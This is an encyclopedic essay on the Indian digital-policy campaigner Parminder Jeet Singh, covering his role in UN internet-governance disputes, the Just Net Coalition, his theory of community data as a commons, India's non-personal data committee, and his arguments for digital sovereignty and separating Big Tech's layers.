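# Parminder Jeet Singh on data commons, digital sovereignty and UN-based AI governance

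## Who Parminder Jeet Singh is and the dispute over internet governance he joined

Parminder Jeet Singh is an Indian researcher and campaigner on digital policy. For many years he ran IT for Change, a non-profit in Bengaluru that works on digital technology and social justice. Since the mid-2000s he has argued about who should write the rules for the internet, data and, more recently, AI. He holds that communities should have economic rights over the data that comes from them, that countries of the Global South need their own digital and AI capacity, and that governments should make global digital rules at the UN, with companies limited to an advisory role. He formed his position on the UN first, during a dispute over internet governance that peaked in 2013 and 2014.

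IT for Change has special consultative status with the UN's Economic and Social Council, which gives a non-governmental organisation access to UN meetings, and Singh spent much of his career attending them. He was the first elected co-coordinator of the Civil Society Internet Governance Caucus, a global network of campaigners, and for three years from 2008 he was special adviser to the chair of the UN's Internet Governance Forum. He later sat on two UN working groups. According to re:publica's 2019 conference profile, *Parminder Jeet Singh*, the UN also invited him to address the General Assembly in 2015.

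Singh also served on Indian government committees. Aspen Digital's *Parminder Singh* lists the one that drafted the country's first e-commerce policy, a National Security Council committee on cyber-security and the expert committee on data governance. He also joined a task force on digital public infrastructure (shared systems such as digital identity and payments) in Think20, the network of think tanks that advises the G20.

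He no longer runs IT for Change, though it is unclear exactly when he left. A news report still called him executive director in September 2023. The World Economic Forum's *Parminder Jeet Singh*, a profile with a 2024 copyright line, says he held the post "till recently", which suggests that he left in late 2023 or in 2024. Anita Gurumurthy, his co-author since at least 2006, is now executive director. Loughborough University London's *Anita Gurumurthy* describes her as a founding member, while Singh's own profiles call him a director but never a founder.

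### What the 2005 summit left open

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit in the United States, coordinates the system that ensures no two websites share a name and no two machines on the public network share a numerical address. As Malcolm (2013) explains in *Brazil Summit heralds major Internet governance reforms*, the arrangement arose because the engineers who had developed the network managed it, and the US government, their main patron, oversaw them. Until 2016 ICANN worked under a contract with the US Department of Commerce that covered changes to the root zone, the master file at the top of the domain-name system. No other government had comparable power over the root zone.

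The UN's World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005, tried and failed to settle who should be in charge of the internet. Governments used the closing document, the Tunis Agenda, to ask the UN to set up the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual meeting where governments, companies, engineers and campaigners discuss policy but do not adopt it. The forum first met in 2006. Governments also promised "enhanced cooperation" in the agenda, which would let them carry out their roles in international internet policy "on an equal footing". They would consult everyone else and would not be involved in day-to-day technical work. Nobody at Tunis specified which institution would do this.

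Singh thought the summit had left this unfinished. Answering a UN questionnaire on behalf of IT for Change, Singh (2013) wrote that enhanced cooperation had "not been implemented at all". In his view, occasional agreements between ICANN and some UN agency did not count, because Tunis had called for a standing mechanism in which all governments had the same status. Best Bits, a network of civil-society groups, gave a milder answer to the same questionnaire. It saw partial progress, for instance in the committee through which governments advise ICANN, but conceded that no global body dealt comprehensively with data protection. The two answers are fairly close on the facts but differ on whether a patchwork of existing bodies is enough.

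Singh had been pressing the point for years. IT for Change's *Information about the suitability of Parminder Jeet Singh*, a nomination paper and therefore not a neutral source, reports that organisers of the 2008 IGF in Hyderabad turned down a workshop on enhanced cooperation. Singh then won over some developing-country governments, and the subject was taken up in a plenary session with him on the panel.

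In multilateral governance, governments make the rules, usually in a UN body. They may consult others, but they make the final decision. In multistakeholder governance, governments, companies, technical bodies and civil society make rules together, in some versions as equals. Versions differ in whether all participants share in the decision or some only advise. A company that comments on a draft or sits on an advisory panel is only consulted, while one that has a vote, or whose agreement is needed for consensus, helps make the rules. Yojana's *Who Governs the Internet* (2014) describes the multistakeholder model as guaranteeing every stakeholder a seat at the table, in a consultative or a decision-making capacity "depending who you ask".

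Singh wants governments to consult widely but make the decisions themselves. In his 2013 answer he welcomed civil-society groups that bring in people whom governments represent badly, such as women, disabled people and indigenous communities. But he opposed giving these groups a vote or a veto, because a policy can end in the use of state force and only governments' claim to represent people can be checked, "howsoever imperfect" it may be. He gave business the narrower role of providing the knowledge of markets that policymakers need, because a company speaks for its shareholders and adds no new constituency. He admitted in the same answer that many governments, perhaps most, fail the test of full democracy. His case therefore rests on governments being the least bad representatives available, which is a much weaker claim than that they are good ones.

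### Snowden, and two readings of him

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, disclosed that the agency was monitoring communications around the world. Civil-society groups at first largely agreed in their response. On 10 June a broad alliance took a joint protest to the UN Human Rights Council. Kovacs (2013) reproduces the protest in *Civil society statement to the UN HRC on the impact of state*.

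Singh drew an institutional conclusion. On 23 August he sent fellow campaigners a draft statement for a UN working group and asked for signatures; Mercier (2013), in *URGENT*, passed it on to a Canadian mailing list. The internet, he wrote, could no longer stay tied to "the political and business interests of one country". The draft contained three proposals:

- A new UN body, either a committee of the General Assembly or something looser, would handle the social, economic and cultural side of internet policy, with advisory groups of stakeholders attached.
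- A technical oversight board of 10 to 15 people, two or three from each of five world regions, would replace the US government as ICANN's supervisor, and ICANN would gain immunity from US law.
- A framework convention, on the pattern of the climate convention, would fix general principles first and leave specific treaties for later.

By September, 43 organisations and networks supported the plan, according to Singh. The draft also mentions "digital sovereignty", a phrase Singh later adopted, but as a worry. Countries had begun to take digital sovereignty measures after Edward Snowden's disclosures, and the drafters thought that only global rules could keep the internet global.

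Matthew Shears, a defender of the existing arrangements, drew the opposite lesson. In the Common Dreams version of *Snowden and the Politics of Internet Governance* (2014), he objected that people were conflating surveillance with internet governance for political reasons. Shears (2014) pointed to Pakistan's September 2013 statement at the Human Rights Council, which linked the spying to the need for a new governance order. The statement's supporters included Russia, China, Iran, Cuba and Zimbabwe. That list strengthens his warning, since several of those governments censor heavily at home, but it does less to answer Singh's complaint that one government held a supervisory power that all the others lacked.

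Even the engineers had started to shift their position on that complaint. On 7 October the heads of ICANN and the other main technical bodies issued a statement from Montevideo that called for faster globalisation of ICANN's functions, according to the Internet Governance Project, an academic research group. So by late 2013 a fair number of people on both sides wanted the US role to end, but they disagreed about what should replace it.

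### The Delhi Declaration and the São Paulo meeting

On 24 September 2013, Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, whose own communications the United States had monitored, told the UN General Assembly that the internet needed multilateral mechanisms. Within days she met ICANN's chief executive, Fadi Chehadé, and then announced a conference in São Paulo, according to Varon and Githaiga's *NETmundial* (2014). Although her speech had called for a multilateral solution, the conference, NETmundial, was a multistakeholder event with ICANN among its organisers.

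In February 2014, two months before the Brazilian conference opened, participants at a civil-society meeting in New Delhi formed the Just Net Coalition. IT for Change was a founding member and Singh a key organiser. In March, the coalition sent its principles to the Brazilian organisers as a work in progress titled *Towards a Just and Equitable Internet for All* (2014). It then issued them as its founding text, *The Delhi Declaration* (2014).

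The Declaration is a collective document of 21 principles, so its wording is the coalition's and not Singh's alone. It starts from the premise that the internet has become social infrastructure and, in crucial respects, a global commons, and that large corporations and "certain national governments" have taken control of it. The coalition's economic demands include fair taxation of cross-border e-commerce, and email, search and social networks available to all as public goods. To protect individuals, it also demands that people be free from mass surveillance and that nobody should need internet access to use a public service.

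The coalition asked for global governance institutions anchored to the UN system, with "ongoing and deep participation" by non-governmental groups, which would have to disclose their funding and membership. It held that only those who legitimately and directly represent people should make public policy, which rules out formal political power for corporations. It added that engineers have no mandate to decide questions about the internet's effects on society. It also wanted a new international institution to take over the US role in the root zone. Under the twelfth principle, personal data belongs to the individual and "social data" to the social group. This principle drew little notice at the time, but Singh's later work on data starts from much the same idea.

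The dispute at the São Paulo meeting on 23 and 24 April 2014 centred on wording. An earlier draft had leaned towards an "equal footing" model of multistakeholder governance, which put companies level with governments, whereas the Tunis Agenda had used the phrase for governments' standing with one another. The final statement returned to the Tunis formula of stakeholders in their "respective roles and responsibilities", though Sarkar notes in *Whither a just and equitable Internet?* that it added that those roles would evolve. Ermert (2014), in *World internet cup in Brazil*, reported that the organisers presented the text as "rough consensus" and that Cuba, India and Russia openly opposed it. India's own proposal had been before the UN since 2011.

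### Why civil society split

Both wings of civil society left São Paulo unhappy, largely over the same omissions. The statement was weak on mass surveillance and postponed a decision on net neutrality, the rule that networks treat all traffic alike. In *The JNC Response to the NetMundial Outcome Document* (2014), the coalition referred readers to Best Bits' list of complaints and said that it shared many of them. The two wings differed in their judgement of the process.

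The coalition based its argument on Article 25 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which gives every citizen the right to take part in public affairs, directly or through chosen representatives. It reasoned that corporations are not citizens, and that giving them rights in policymaking equal to those of people would dilute citizens' rights. People answerable to citizens should therefore make public-policy decisions, or at least be able to override them. The coalition also cited two passages on copyright that business representatives had secured at a late stage, after the organisers had said that new issues would need consensus. It left open whether this was a fault of an immature system or showed a model that "ultimately only works for the few".

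The copyright episode is decent evidence that well-resourced parties can sway an open process in their favor. It is a weak argument for the UN in particular, because lobbyists also try to influence delegations there.

The groups on the other side thought the process could be repaired. Best Bits found it "far more difficult to come together to create than to come together to critique" and expected the first result of such a method to be incomplete. Niels ten Oever of the free-expression group Article 19, in an interview for Elektor's *Inside NETmundial*, called the omission of surveillance from the draft "unbelievable" but valued a meeting where groups outside government had actual influence and not just seats. He too wanted better representation of the Global South. The Association for Progressive Communications, an international network of digital-rights groups, considered the bottom-up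 drafting the event's key legacy.

Some writers also distrusted the UN. Chaturvedi (2014) argued against a UN committee in an Indian newspaper column, *For an unfettered Internet*, citing the UN's "severe limitations of expertise, speed and, above all, transparency". These writers preferred a flawed but open process to one that governments could close to others. Campaigners who had just helped shape the text at São Paulo also stood to lose that influence.

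The tone had hardened by October 2014, when Best Bits gathered signatures for recommendations to a conference of the UN's telecommunications agency. In *Time-sensitive*, an email to several civil-society lists, Singh (2014) told Best Bits supporters to choose between democratic governance, which he granted was slow, "perhaps even painfully slow", and "neoliberal governance by the elite". He thought the choice would be permanent. Gurstein (2014), in the same thread, found it "extremely disappointing" that so much of civil society was not defending democracy as he understood it.

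A month later ICANN and Brazil's internet steering committee launched a follow-up body, the NETmundial Initiative, with the World Economic Forum as host. The coalition saw this as the corporate turn it had predicted and refused to take part, in a statement titled *The Caravan Has Set Out for a Neo-liberal Capture of Global Governance* (2014). *Multistakeholderism Unmasked* (2015), from the Berlin policy institute GPPi, describes an intense debate among civil-society groups over the initiative, which some of them criticized as a would-be "Security Council" for the internet.

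In January 2015 the coalition announced its own gathering, the Internet Social Forum. CircleID's *Occupy IG* (2015) interpreted the plan as a bid for "a total reordering" of internet governance. The Brazilian campaigner Afonso (2015) was puzzled and asked in an email, *Internet Social Forum*, whether the coalition wanted governments to occupy the internet. His question was not quite fair to the Declaration, which asks for wide participation, but it shows how the coalition sounded to people who had spent years limiting governments' role in internet governance.

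### The Digital Justice Manifesto

On 25 November 2019, alongside that year's IGF in Berlin, the Just Net Coalition published its *Digital justice manifesto* (2019), which grew out of a three-day workshop in Bangkok the previous March. *The Digital Justice Manifesto*, from the Belgian research centre CETRI, names Singh as one of the manifesto's authors. It also records his defence of the manifesto's length, some 15 pages, which was that the drafters had chosen to be comprehensive rather than punchy.

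The manifesto reaffirms the Delhi Declaration but focuses more on data, which is the subject of half of its 16 principles, compared with one of 21 in the 2014 declaration. The coalition demanded that people own the data about them, individually and as communities, and that nations decide the terms on which data leaves the country. It also demanded that the taxi drivers, traders and farmers who generate a platform's data have economic rights in it and a say in running the platform, for example through seats on its board.

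A second group of demands concerns software and infrastructure. The coalition wanted search engines, social networks, payment services and e-commerce platforms to operate as public utilities, even where private firms provide them, and it wanted regulators to break up global data monopolies. It also wanted societies to decide democratically which activities to turn into data, and to refuse some outright whatever the promised benefits. It assigned most governance work to national and local institutions, "while some could be global". The manifesto never mentions the UN by name, a marked change of emphasis from Delhi.

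CETRI found one large gap, the environmental impact of digital technology, but reported that the coalition had decided, at a meeting before publication, to set up a working group on the subject. The old split has also narrowed. The Global Digital Justice Forum, a later alliance that includes IT for Change and the coalition, lists both the Declaration and the manifesto among its work. The Association for Progressive Communications, which had praised the drafting at São Paulo, has published that alliance's call to action for the UN's 20-year review of WSIS.

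## Who should hold economic rights over data

The Just Net Coalition's Delhi Declaration assigned "social data" to the social group but did not explain what such ownership would involve. Singh's *Data and Digital Intelligence Common* (2019) attempted a theory. He aimed it partly at fellow campaigners who, in his view, mistook data for ordinary knowledge that anyone should be free to take. Singh and Gurumurthy's *Data Sharing Requires a Data Commons Framework Law* (2020) turned the theory into an outline for legislation. They then answered critics in a long discussion draft, *Economic Governance of Data* (2021).

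### Why a group should hold the rights

Britain, France and India had all published AI strategies that called for wider access to data, and mostly expected companies to share it once the state offered security and protection from liability. Singh and Gurumurthy think this expectation is mistaken, because exclusive data is the largest collectors' main business advantage. Uber and Facebook did release some data through public-interest schemes, and Waymo, Google's sister company, published training data for self-driving cars, though only for non-commercial use. The strategies were meant to help domestic competitors, and none of these releases does. Singh and Gurumurthy's doubt about voluntary sharing is the best-supported premise of their argument. A British government panel, which they cite, saw only limited scope in 2019 for data trusts (bodies that manage data on others' behalf) to increase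 competition in existing markets.

Their second premise is that where no law assigns ownership of data, practice establishes it. Digital companies offer free or cheap services, gather data through them and treat it as their property. As more investment depends on this practice, it becomes a default property law. The companies answer that data is open to all, so rivals can collect it too. Singh and Gurumurthy reply that a newcomer would need a platform on the scale of Google Maps to collect the data, and cannot build one without already having it.

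The third premise is that data about a group yields detailed intelligence about it, which gives whoever holds the data power over the group's members. In the 2021 draft, Singh and Gurumurthy cite Indian restaurant owners, who complained that food-delivery companies withheld data about the restaurants' own customers. The companies used such data to set up competing kitchens. An individual can do little about this, because one person's record adds almost nothing to an anonymised pool and so sells for almost nothing, but the group may lose a great deal once a company can use the pool to exploit its members.

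They conclude that the group should hold the primary economic rights, meaning the first claim on the data's value and the final say when claims conflict. The collector and others could still have rights to use the data. Personal data law already treats a person's data as an extension of the person, and they apply the same idea to communities.

That last step is the weakest. The premises show that somebody has to legislate and that groups need protection, but a competition authority could order a company to share data without declaring anyone its owner. Singh and Gurumurthy answer that competition law works case by case and only after the damage is done, and that a platform can simply refuse to deal with a data cooperative that has no legal rights to back it. This is a good argument for a collective right of access, but less clearly one for ownership, especially of data about roads or weather,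 which describes nobody in particular.

### Four categories and a commons

Singh and Gurumurthy sort data by where it comes from:

- Personal data identifies an individual, who holds most of the rights to it.
- Public data comes from government agencies, which hold the economic rights and often publish it.
- Private data arises wholly or substantially inside an organisation, which may keep it for its own use.
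- Community data is non-personal data that comes from a group of people, or from things and natural phenomena associated with them, and not from inside the collecting firm.

Singh and Gurumurthy call community data a "common pool resource", a term from the political economist Elinor Ostrom. Her standard cases include pastures and forests, where it is hard to keep people out and each user's take leaves less for the rest. Users can protect such a resource through shared rules. Open access has no rules, so in practice the best-equipped collector takes the most. Calling the data a commons lets Singh and Gurumurthy claim that a community may admit some users, refuse others and set conditions.

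Ostrom judged resource governance by six criteria: economic efficiency, fiscal equivalence (those who benefit bear the costs), redistributional equity, accountability, fit with local people's values, and sustainability. Singh and Gurumurthy report that exclusive corporate control of data performs poorly on all six. Their 2020 brief does not show the scoring, which Singh did in a 2019 paper. That paper's summary describes his use of Ostrom's framework as "somewhat summarily" done, so the result is better read as an illustration than as a test. Singh and Gurumurthy also list her eight design principles for a lasting commons, including clear group boundaries and graduated penalties for rule-breakers, but leave applying them to data for later.

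A more basic problem with the label is that data does not run out. In 2020 Singh and Gurumurthy called it "a rivalrous system resource" and cited the legal scholar Nadezhda Purtova in support. Yet Purtova (2021), in *Important questions to answer before talking of "data commons"*, a note for an IT for Change series, says that data is not rival, since one person's use does not deplete it. She distinguishes two meanings of "data commons", an economic claim that data has the properties of a pasture and a political claim that people should hold data in common. Ostrom's design principles belong to the first, and Purtova thinks they carry over to the second only to a limited extent, if at all.

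By January 2021 Singh and Gurumurthy were themselves calling data "non-rival", to support their point that a company that shares its data can go on using it. Their case for a collective right never depended on data being scarce, so it still stands, but their appeal to Ostrom is much weaker without scarcity. The 2021 draft relies more on legal precedent. Under the Nagoya Protocol, an international agreement on genetic resources, users need the prior informed consent of the countries and communities concerned and must share the benefits with them. The Indian state of Kerala adopted a policy in 2008 that treats traditional knowledge as a "knowledge commons" with conditions on commercial use. Like data, traditional knowledge does not run out when people use it, so it is a closer comparison than a forest.

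Purtova and van Maanen (2022), in *Thinking of data as an economic good*, accept that data can be a club good, which many can use at once but an owner can withhold, and also part of a larger common-pool resource. They object mainly to the economic approach itself, arguing that its models only show how to get more or better data and may distract a government that wants privacy or a stronger digital economy. Singh's collaborators Gurumurthy and Chami have changed their position somewhat. *Governing the Resource of Data*, a later paper they wrote without Singh, finds that neither individualist nor collective approaches go far enough and proposes a "semi-commons".

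### The draft framework law

Singh and Gurumurthy propose a National and Community Data (Protection and Sharing) Act, a framework law that would set general principles and leave the details to later rules. They cite the European Union's water directive of 2000 as one of their models. The Act would make each community the default owner of its community data. The community would act through a trustee, which for a town or district could be the nearest unit of government, working through a properly constituted body. Companies that collect the data would become its custodians and follow the trustee's rules. The nation would hold overall controlling rights over data from its territory, so long as this did not "unduly" affect private data rights.

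An independent National Data Trust, with quasi-judicial powers, would decide what data companies must share and on what terms. It could order companies to share data for free or for a fee on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms, or leave the data to regulated markets. It could also reward collectors who had added substantial value and apply different rules to small businesses. Existing practices in a sector would remain lawful until regulators wrote rules for it, so the Act would change little at first.

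An invented example shows how this might work. Suppose a ride-hailing firm, RideCo, operates in an Indian city.

| RideCo's data | Category | Holder of primary rights | Terms of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rider's name and trip history | Personal | The rider | Outside the Act; personal data law applies |
| Road-closure notices from the city | Public | The city government | Open publication |
| Test results for RideCo's dispatch software | Private | RideCo | No duty to share |
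| Current speed and surface condition of each street, without names | Community | Residents, with a municipal trustee | Free to the public bus operator |
| Congestion forecasts that RideCo computes from street speeds | Community, with value added | Residents, with some rights for RideCo | FRAND fee for a local start-up |
| An archive of past street speeds | Community | Residents, with a municipal trustee | Sale to property developers in a regulated market |

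In the 2021 draft, Singh and Gurumurthy accept that a rival could gather the same road data as Uber, but they argue that society would then pay twice for one resource, as it would if two companies each built an electricity grid.

### The Gopalakrishnan committee

Singh soon had a chance to put these ideas to the government as a member of an expert committee on non-personal data. India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) had appointed the eight-member committee in September 2019, and Kris Gopalakrishnan, a co-founder of the technology company Infosys, chaired it. The committee wrote its reports collectively, but they clearly resemble Singh's own work.

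The committee published a first draft in July 2020. According to PRS Legislative Research's *Expert Committee Report on Non-Personal Data Governance Framework*, the draft divided non-personal data into public, community and private data. Communities would exercise their rights through trustees, such as the health ministry for citizens' health data. Anyone could request data for a sovereign, public-interest or economic purpose. Companies would share raw data for free, including data they had collected privately, but could charge fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) fees where they had added significant value. Algorithms were exempt from sharing. A new Non-Personal Data Authority would settle disputes.

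IT for Change's *Treating Data as Commons*, published in The Hindu newspaper, defends the draft by comparing data to infrastructure. It argues that industrial economies ran roads and electricity as public or closely regulated utilities, and that a digital economy should do the same with data. Companies would then compete on the services they build rather than on exclusive access to data.

The committee received more than 1,500 responses, and most stakeholders opposed mandatory sharing, according to Mondaq's *Summary of the Revised Report of the Committee of Experts*. The December version, MeitY's *Report by the Committee of Experts on Non-Personal Data Governance Framework* (2020), made no recommendation on for-profit sharing between businesses. It kept compulsory sharing only for "high-value datasets", which a government body or non-profit trustee would assemble for the public good. Firms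 that only process data for others would not have to share it.

The change was only a partial defeat for Singh, whose main reason for compulsory sharing was to help domestic firms compete with Big Tech. The committee listed new business opportunities among the uses of high-value datasets, and any organisation registered in India could ask for access.

### Hard cases

Communities overlap. RideCo's street data describes the city's residents, but it also describes the drivers, who might want to use it to bargain over pay. Singh and Gurumurthy concede "a lot of overlaps and boundary vagueness" and propose a legal fiction, an assumption that the law adopts because it is useful, with the regulator deciding who counts as the community. That would let the system run, but the regulator would still not know whether the drivers or the residents should prevail. The committee's definition of a community,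 "any group of people that are bound by common interests and purposes", is too broad to help. This gap is common in the literature. In *Through thick and thin*, Fia and van Maanen find that the meaning of "community" has received far less attention than the idea itself.

A harder problem arises when a majority controls data about a minority. Trip data without names could still show when people gather at a minority's places of worship, and a city trustee answers mainly to the majority. The committee recognised part of this danger, proposing in July to treat data that could harm a group as sensitive and in December to let non-profit bodies complain to the Authority on a community's behalf. Singh and Gurumurthy count this protection against collective harm as an advantage over European law. But the same community right also covers profit from the data. In *The emerging framework for non-personal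 data protection in India*, a study led from the Geneva Graduate Institute, Mishra and Agarwal (2026) find no clear sign that preventing harm would take priority over profit.

Singh and Gurumurthy's 2020 brief leaves open the point at which data that a firm has processed heavily becomes the firm's own. In July the committee answered by letting firms charge for the value they add and exempting algorithms from sharing. This protects innovators, but it fits awkwardly with the argument for community rights, which held that a company's power comes from the intelligence it extracts from data. RideCo, for example, could hand over all its street speeds and keep the forecasting system that makes them valuable.

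### Objections and replies

On privacy, critics doubt that non-personal data stays non-personal. Mishra and Agarwal point out that companies usually hold mixed datasets, and that combining several anonymised sets can often re-identify individuals. The committee acknowledged this risk. Under its December proposals, re-identified data would fall back under personal data law, and companies would have to let people opt out of anonymisation in advance. Mishra and Agarwal call the opt-out largely futile in a country where many users would not understand it. Singh and Gurumurthy present it as a form of prior consent, although it does not require people to agree first, and they offer no technical answer to re-identification.

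Critics of state control note that a ministry could hold data, act as the community's trustee and request data for undefined "sovereign" purposes that the Authority could not review. Some have called the plan nationalisation. Mishra and Agarwal cite a 2019 press report that the road transport ministry had sold two databases without proper consent, which gives the worry a factual basis. Singh and Gurumurthy share the fear and give it as their reason for rejecting eminent domain, the state's power to take private property for compensation. A government that held data in trust for a community would have legal duties to it, and local bodies would do whatever they could do well. But they admit that the committee gave too little guidance on checks and balances. Their own draft law makes the nearest government unit a likely trustee, so the safeguard depends heavily on courts and regulators that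 the same state appoints.

The property objection is that companies own the data as trade secrets or under copyright. Singh and Gurumurthy reply that copyright does not cover facts, and that the committee asked only for data, not original database designs. On trade secrets, they note that international trade rules do not protect information that is "readily accessible" to others in the field, so companies cannot claim both that rivals are free to collect the same data and that it is secret. But this reply conflicts with their own 2020 argument that rivals could not collect the data without a dominant platform. Their later position, that collection is possible but wasteful, only partly resolves the conflict.

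Mishra and Agarwal argue that compulsory sharing ignores what companies spend on data, and that some firms might leave personal details in their datasets to escape the duty. The reply is that most platform data is a by-product of a service the company would run anyway. Where a firm has made a special investment, such as in weather stations or satellites, the state could reimburse it or regulate its prices as it does for power generators. This is a fair answer to the objection about cost, but it doesn't address evasion. The largest companies, which have the best tools, might also gain most from any shared pool. Singh and Gurumurthy make this criticism of Europe's voluntary schemes. They mention preferences for small domestic firms in their own scheme but don't work out the details.

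### India's personal data laws

Singh supports personal data protection but thinks it cannot settle who should hold economic rights over data. In the 2021 draft, Singh and Gurumurthy treat the right to move one's data to another service, under the Personal Data Protection Bill of 2019, as a modest economic right. They are doubtful about the bill's "consent managers", licensed intermediaries through which people would control who uses their data. They think these may work in finance, where the central bank can compel companies to take part, but see no obvious incentive for social media or e-commerce firms to do so. Their main complaint is that people have no say over, and no share in, the non-personal data that companies make from personal records.

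The Internet Governance Project noted that the government had tried to cover non-personal data in the same bill. The committee advised the government to delete those clauses and pass a separate law. Parliament enacted the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in 2023 without a companion law for non-personal data. Singh and Gurumurthy wrote before the Act, but their complaint about the bill also applies to the Act, because its consent managers are accountable to users only for personal data.

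### What became of the framework

The December 2020 proposals had still not become law when Mishra and Agarwal published their study in January 2026. The government pursued data sharing by other means. In 2022 it published a draft policy on opening up its own non-personal data. It also built the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture, which passes data between organisations through consent managers, and the Open Network for Digital Commerce, which connects sellers, buyers and delivery firms across platforms. Mishra and Agarwal see these measures as a kind of commons approach, but one that the state dominates, with pressure on companies to join and no dedicated law to protect users.

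One result closely resembles the RideCo example. Namma Yatri, a ride-hailing app that the network supports, publishes aggregated data on live traffic, trips and earnings on an open website. A city or a start-up can already use some of the data Singh wanted companies to share. But the residents and drivers it describes have no trustee and no legal right to it. The body that runs the network sets the data-sharing standards and falls outside India's Right to Information Act.

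## Why he wants countries to build and control their own digital and AI systems

Rights over data are of little use to a country that has to rely on foreign firms to store and process it. Besides community data, Singh therefore argues for digital sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to decide on, regulate and supply the data, software, computing power and AI it depends on.

### How dependence builds up

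The argument starts with what AI needs. The largest companies publish much of their AI research and give away many of their tools, which Singh (2020), in *Breaking up Big Tech*, takes as a sign that their advantage lies elsewhere. In his view it lies in data and computing power, and Big Tech holds most of both. He cites a UN estimate that US and Chinese firms made up 90% of the market value of the world's 70 largest digital platforms. In cloud computing, which means renting out storage and processing power over the internet, Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have more than 70% of the world market, according to Internet Policy Review's *Is procurement the missing piece of the digital sovereignty puzzle?*

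Customers find it hard to leave a platform that runs a whole sector, because it has data on everyone's activity while each driver or shopkeeper knows only their own. Singh gives the example of Uber drivers, who would earn more by letting Uber set fares even if a regulator let them set their own, because Uber knows far more about demand. Every trip adds to what the company knows and deepens the dependence, which Singh calls "nearly irreversible".

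Whoever holds this intelligence can in effect control a sector by setting terms for the people who own its cars, kitchens or hospitals. Singh points to the Chinese ride-hailing firm Didi, which began by organising taxi drivers and later advised global carmakers on design because it had the data on how people use cars.

"Nearly irreversible" is probably too strong for ride-hailing, since Namma Yatri, the Indian app that publishes its traffic data, entered a market where Uber was already established. A supplier's power to cut off a customer is easier to demonstrate. In July 2025, after new EU sanctions, the American company Microsoft withdrew its services from Nayara Energy, an Indian company with majority Russian investment, as Samvada World's *India's Quest for Digital Sovereignty* recounts.

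### The central bank example

In 2023 Singh applied the argument to the Reserve Bank of India in a newspaper column, *An 'Atmanirbhar' AI Will Benefit India. Here's Why* ("atmanirbhar" means self-reliant). The bank wanted to use AI to help supervise thousands of financial firms. It had shortlisted seven foreign companies, and Singh expected the winner to develop and run the system.

The supplier would receive sensitive financial data continuously. Contracts usually stop a supplier from taking personal records, but Singh pointed out that anonymised data also shows patterns that could give foreign companies an unfair advantage or that a hostile state could use as a weapon. He also expected models trained partly on foreign data to bring foreign assumptions into Indian supervision. Once the system was in place, the bank would find it very hard to stop using it, even if problems emerged.

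Singh wrote only that documents suggested the bank "may not have" divided the work in a way that kept it in overall control. He inferred the lock-in from people's experience with social media and online shopping, although a central bank, unlike an ordinary user, can negotiate its contracts.

Singh proposed that the bank split the work among a range of contractors and build enough expertise of its own to supervise the system. He cited the European Central Bank, which kept a standing list of European and foreign companies, chose among them according to the sensitivity of each task, and used a European non-profit to find local start-ups. Singh would prefer Indian suppliers, and noted that some foreign central banks already hire them, but the European model he recommends includes foreign firms. Because that model is mostly careful procurement, a reader who rejects his talk of colonisation could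 still accept it.

### Separating Big Tech's layers

In his 2020 paper, Singh also proposes a way to restructure the companies. Competition authorities mostly rely on behavioural remedies, such as fines and orders to change conduct. He thinks these come too late, because regulators cannot see how a company uses data and the company changes its business just enough to comply.

The American legal scholar Lina Khan proposed barring companies that run online marketplaces from also selling on them. Singh thinks this would separate the wrong activities. Alibaba leaves making and trading goods to others, yet it handled 58% of China's online sales.

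Singh also cites the Indian conglomerate Reliance. India bars foreign-funded marketplaces from selling their own goods. The rule did not apply to Reliance until its digital arm, Jio, sold about 10% of its shares to Facebook. He infers that a link to Facebook's WhatsApp and its data was worth more to Reliance than the right to sell its own goods on its platform. The sale also raised money, so it is weaker evidence than the Alibaba figure.

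Singh would instead separate companies by their function in the digital economy:

| Layer | What happens there | Singh's proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Collection of records about people, machines and places | Independent bodies hold the data and give businesses access |
| Cloud computing | Storage and processing | Providers offer a neutral service and take no value from customers' data |
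| Digital intelligence | Development of AI models | Developers supply all buyers on equal terms and stay out of consumer services |
| Consumer services | Rides, shopping, medical care | Firms may build AI for their own use but not become specialist suppliers of it |

Under these rules, Google could develop AI for transport and supply it to carmakers and taxi fleets, but not enter either business. Uber could build AI to run its own rides, but not become a specialist supplier to rivals. Singh presents full separation as an ideal type and would let a new digital regulator choose partial versions to suit each sector. Unlike most antitrust action, the rules would apply before a company had abused its position.

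The main precedent is net neutrality, which separates the companies that carry internet traffic from the services that use it. India's telecom regulator applied the principle in 2016, when it banned the kind of pricing used by Facebook's Free Basics, which offered a few websites without data charges. Singh wants neutrality in the cloud too, because he thinks openness in the lower layers alone helps the companies that dominate the top layer.

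He concedes that separation could make AI somewhat less powerful, but considers the gains from AI so large that society can do without some of them. He does not estimate the loss. He also admits that an AI supplier confined to its own layer might still become too powerful. In that case he would turn to public utilities or joint ownership, such as a trust through which hospitals own the AI that learns from their records.

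In 2020 Singh thought Microsoft was less integrated than Amazon or Google, and possibly more open. That distinction no longer holds. Ramzanali (2025) describes Microsoft as a company that designs chips, runs the second-largest cloud, operates its own AI models and controls the office software in which people use them.

A larger difficulty is that India can regulate what Google does in India but cannot break up a company based in California. For most countries, then, the plan depends on having other suppliers.

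### Digital industrialisation

Singh wants governments to pursue digital industrialisation, a deliberate policy of building domestic data, cloud and AI industries. *Digital Industrialisation in Developing Countries*, his paper for the Commonwealth Secretariat, argues that developing countries need a large public sector to build digital industries, just as they did to build factories. He describes a "mixed economy" between the American model, which leaves most of the work to corporations, and China's state-directed capitalism. Governments would support start-ups, regulate monopolies and run some platforms themselves. Above all, they would build shared databases for sectors such as transport or farming, so that many firms could compete in using the same data.

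An extract from the full paper, Singh (2018), in *Digital economy policies for developing countries*, also recommends that governments buy from domestic firms, as China's did from Alibaba, and that start-ups feel free to copy foreign business models, as most late industrialisers did. Singh would leave much ordinary software to the world market. He admitted that India's attempts at an operating system and Europe's at a search engine "have not been very successful". He expected governments to do better with data, because data is local and they have long experience of managing large collections of it.

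India's digital public infrastructure was one of his models, and in 2018 he called the government's steps "path-breaking". By 2020 he was more cautious, doubting that a few public platforms could displace companies like Uber without laws and a regulator to support them.

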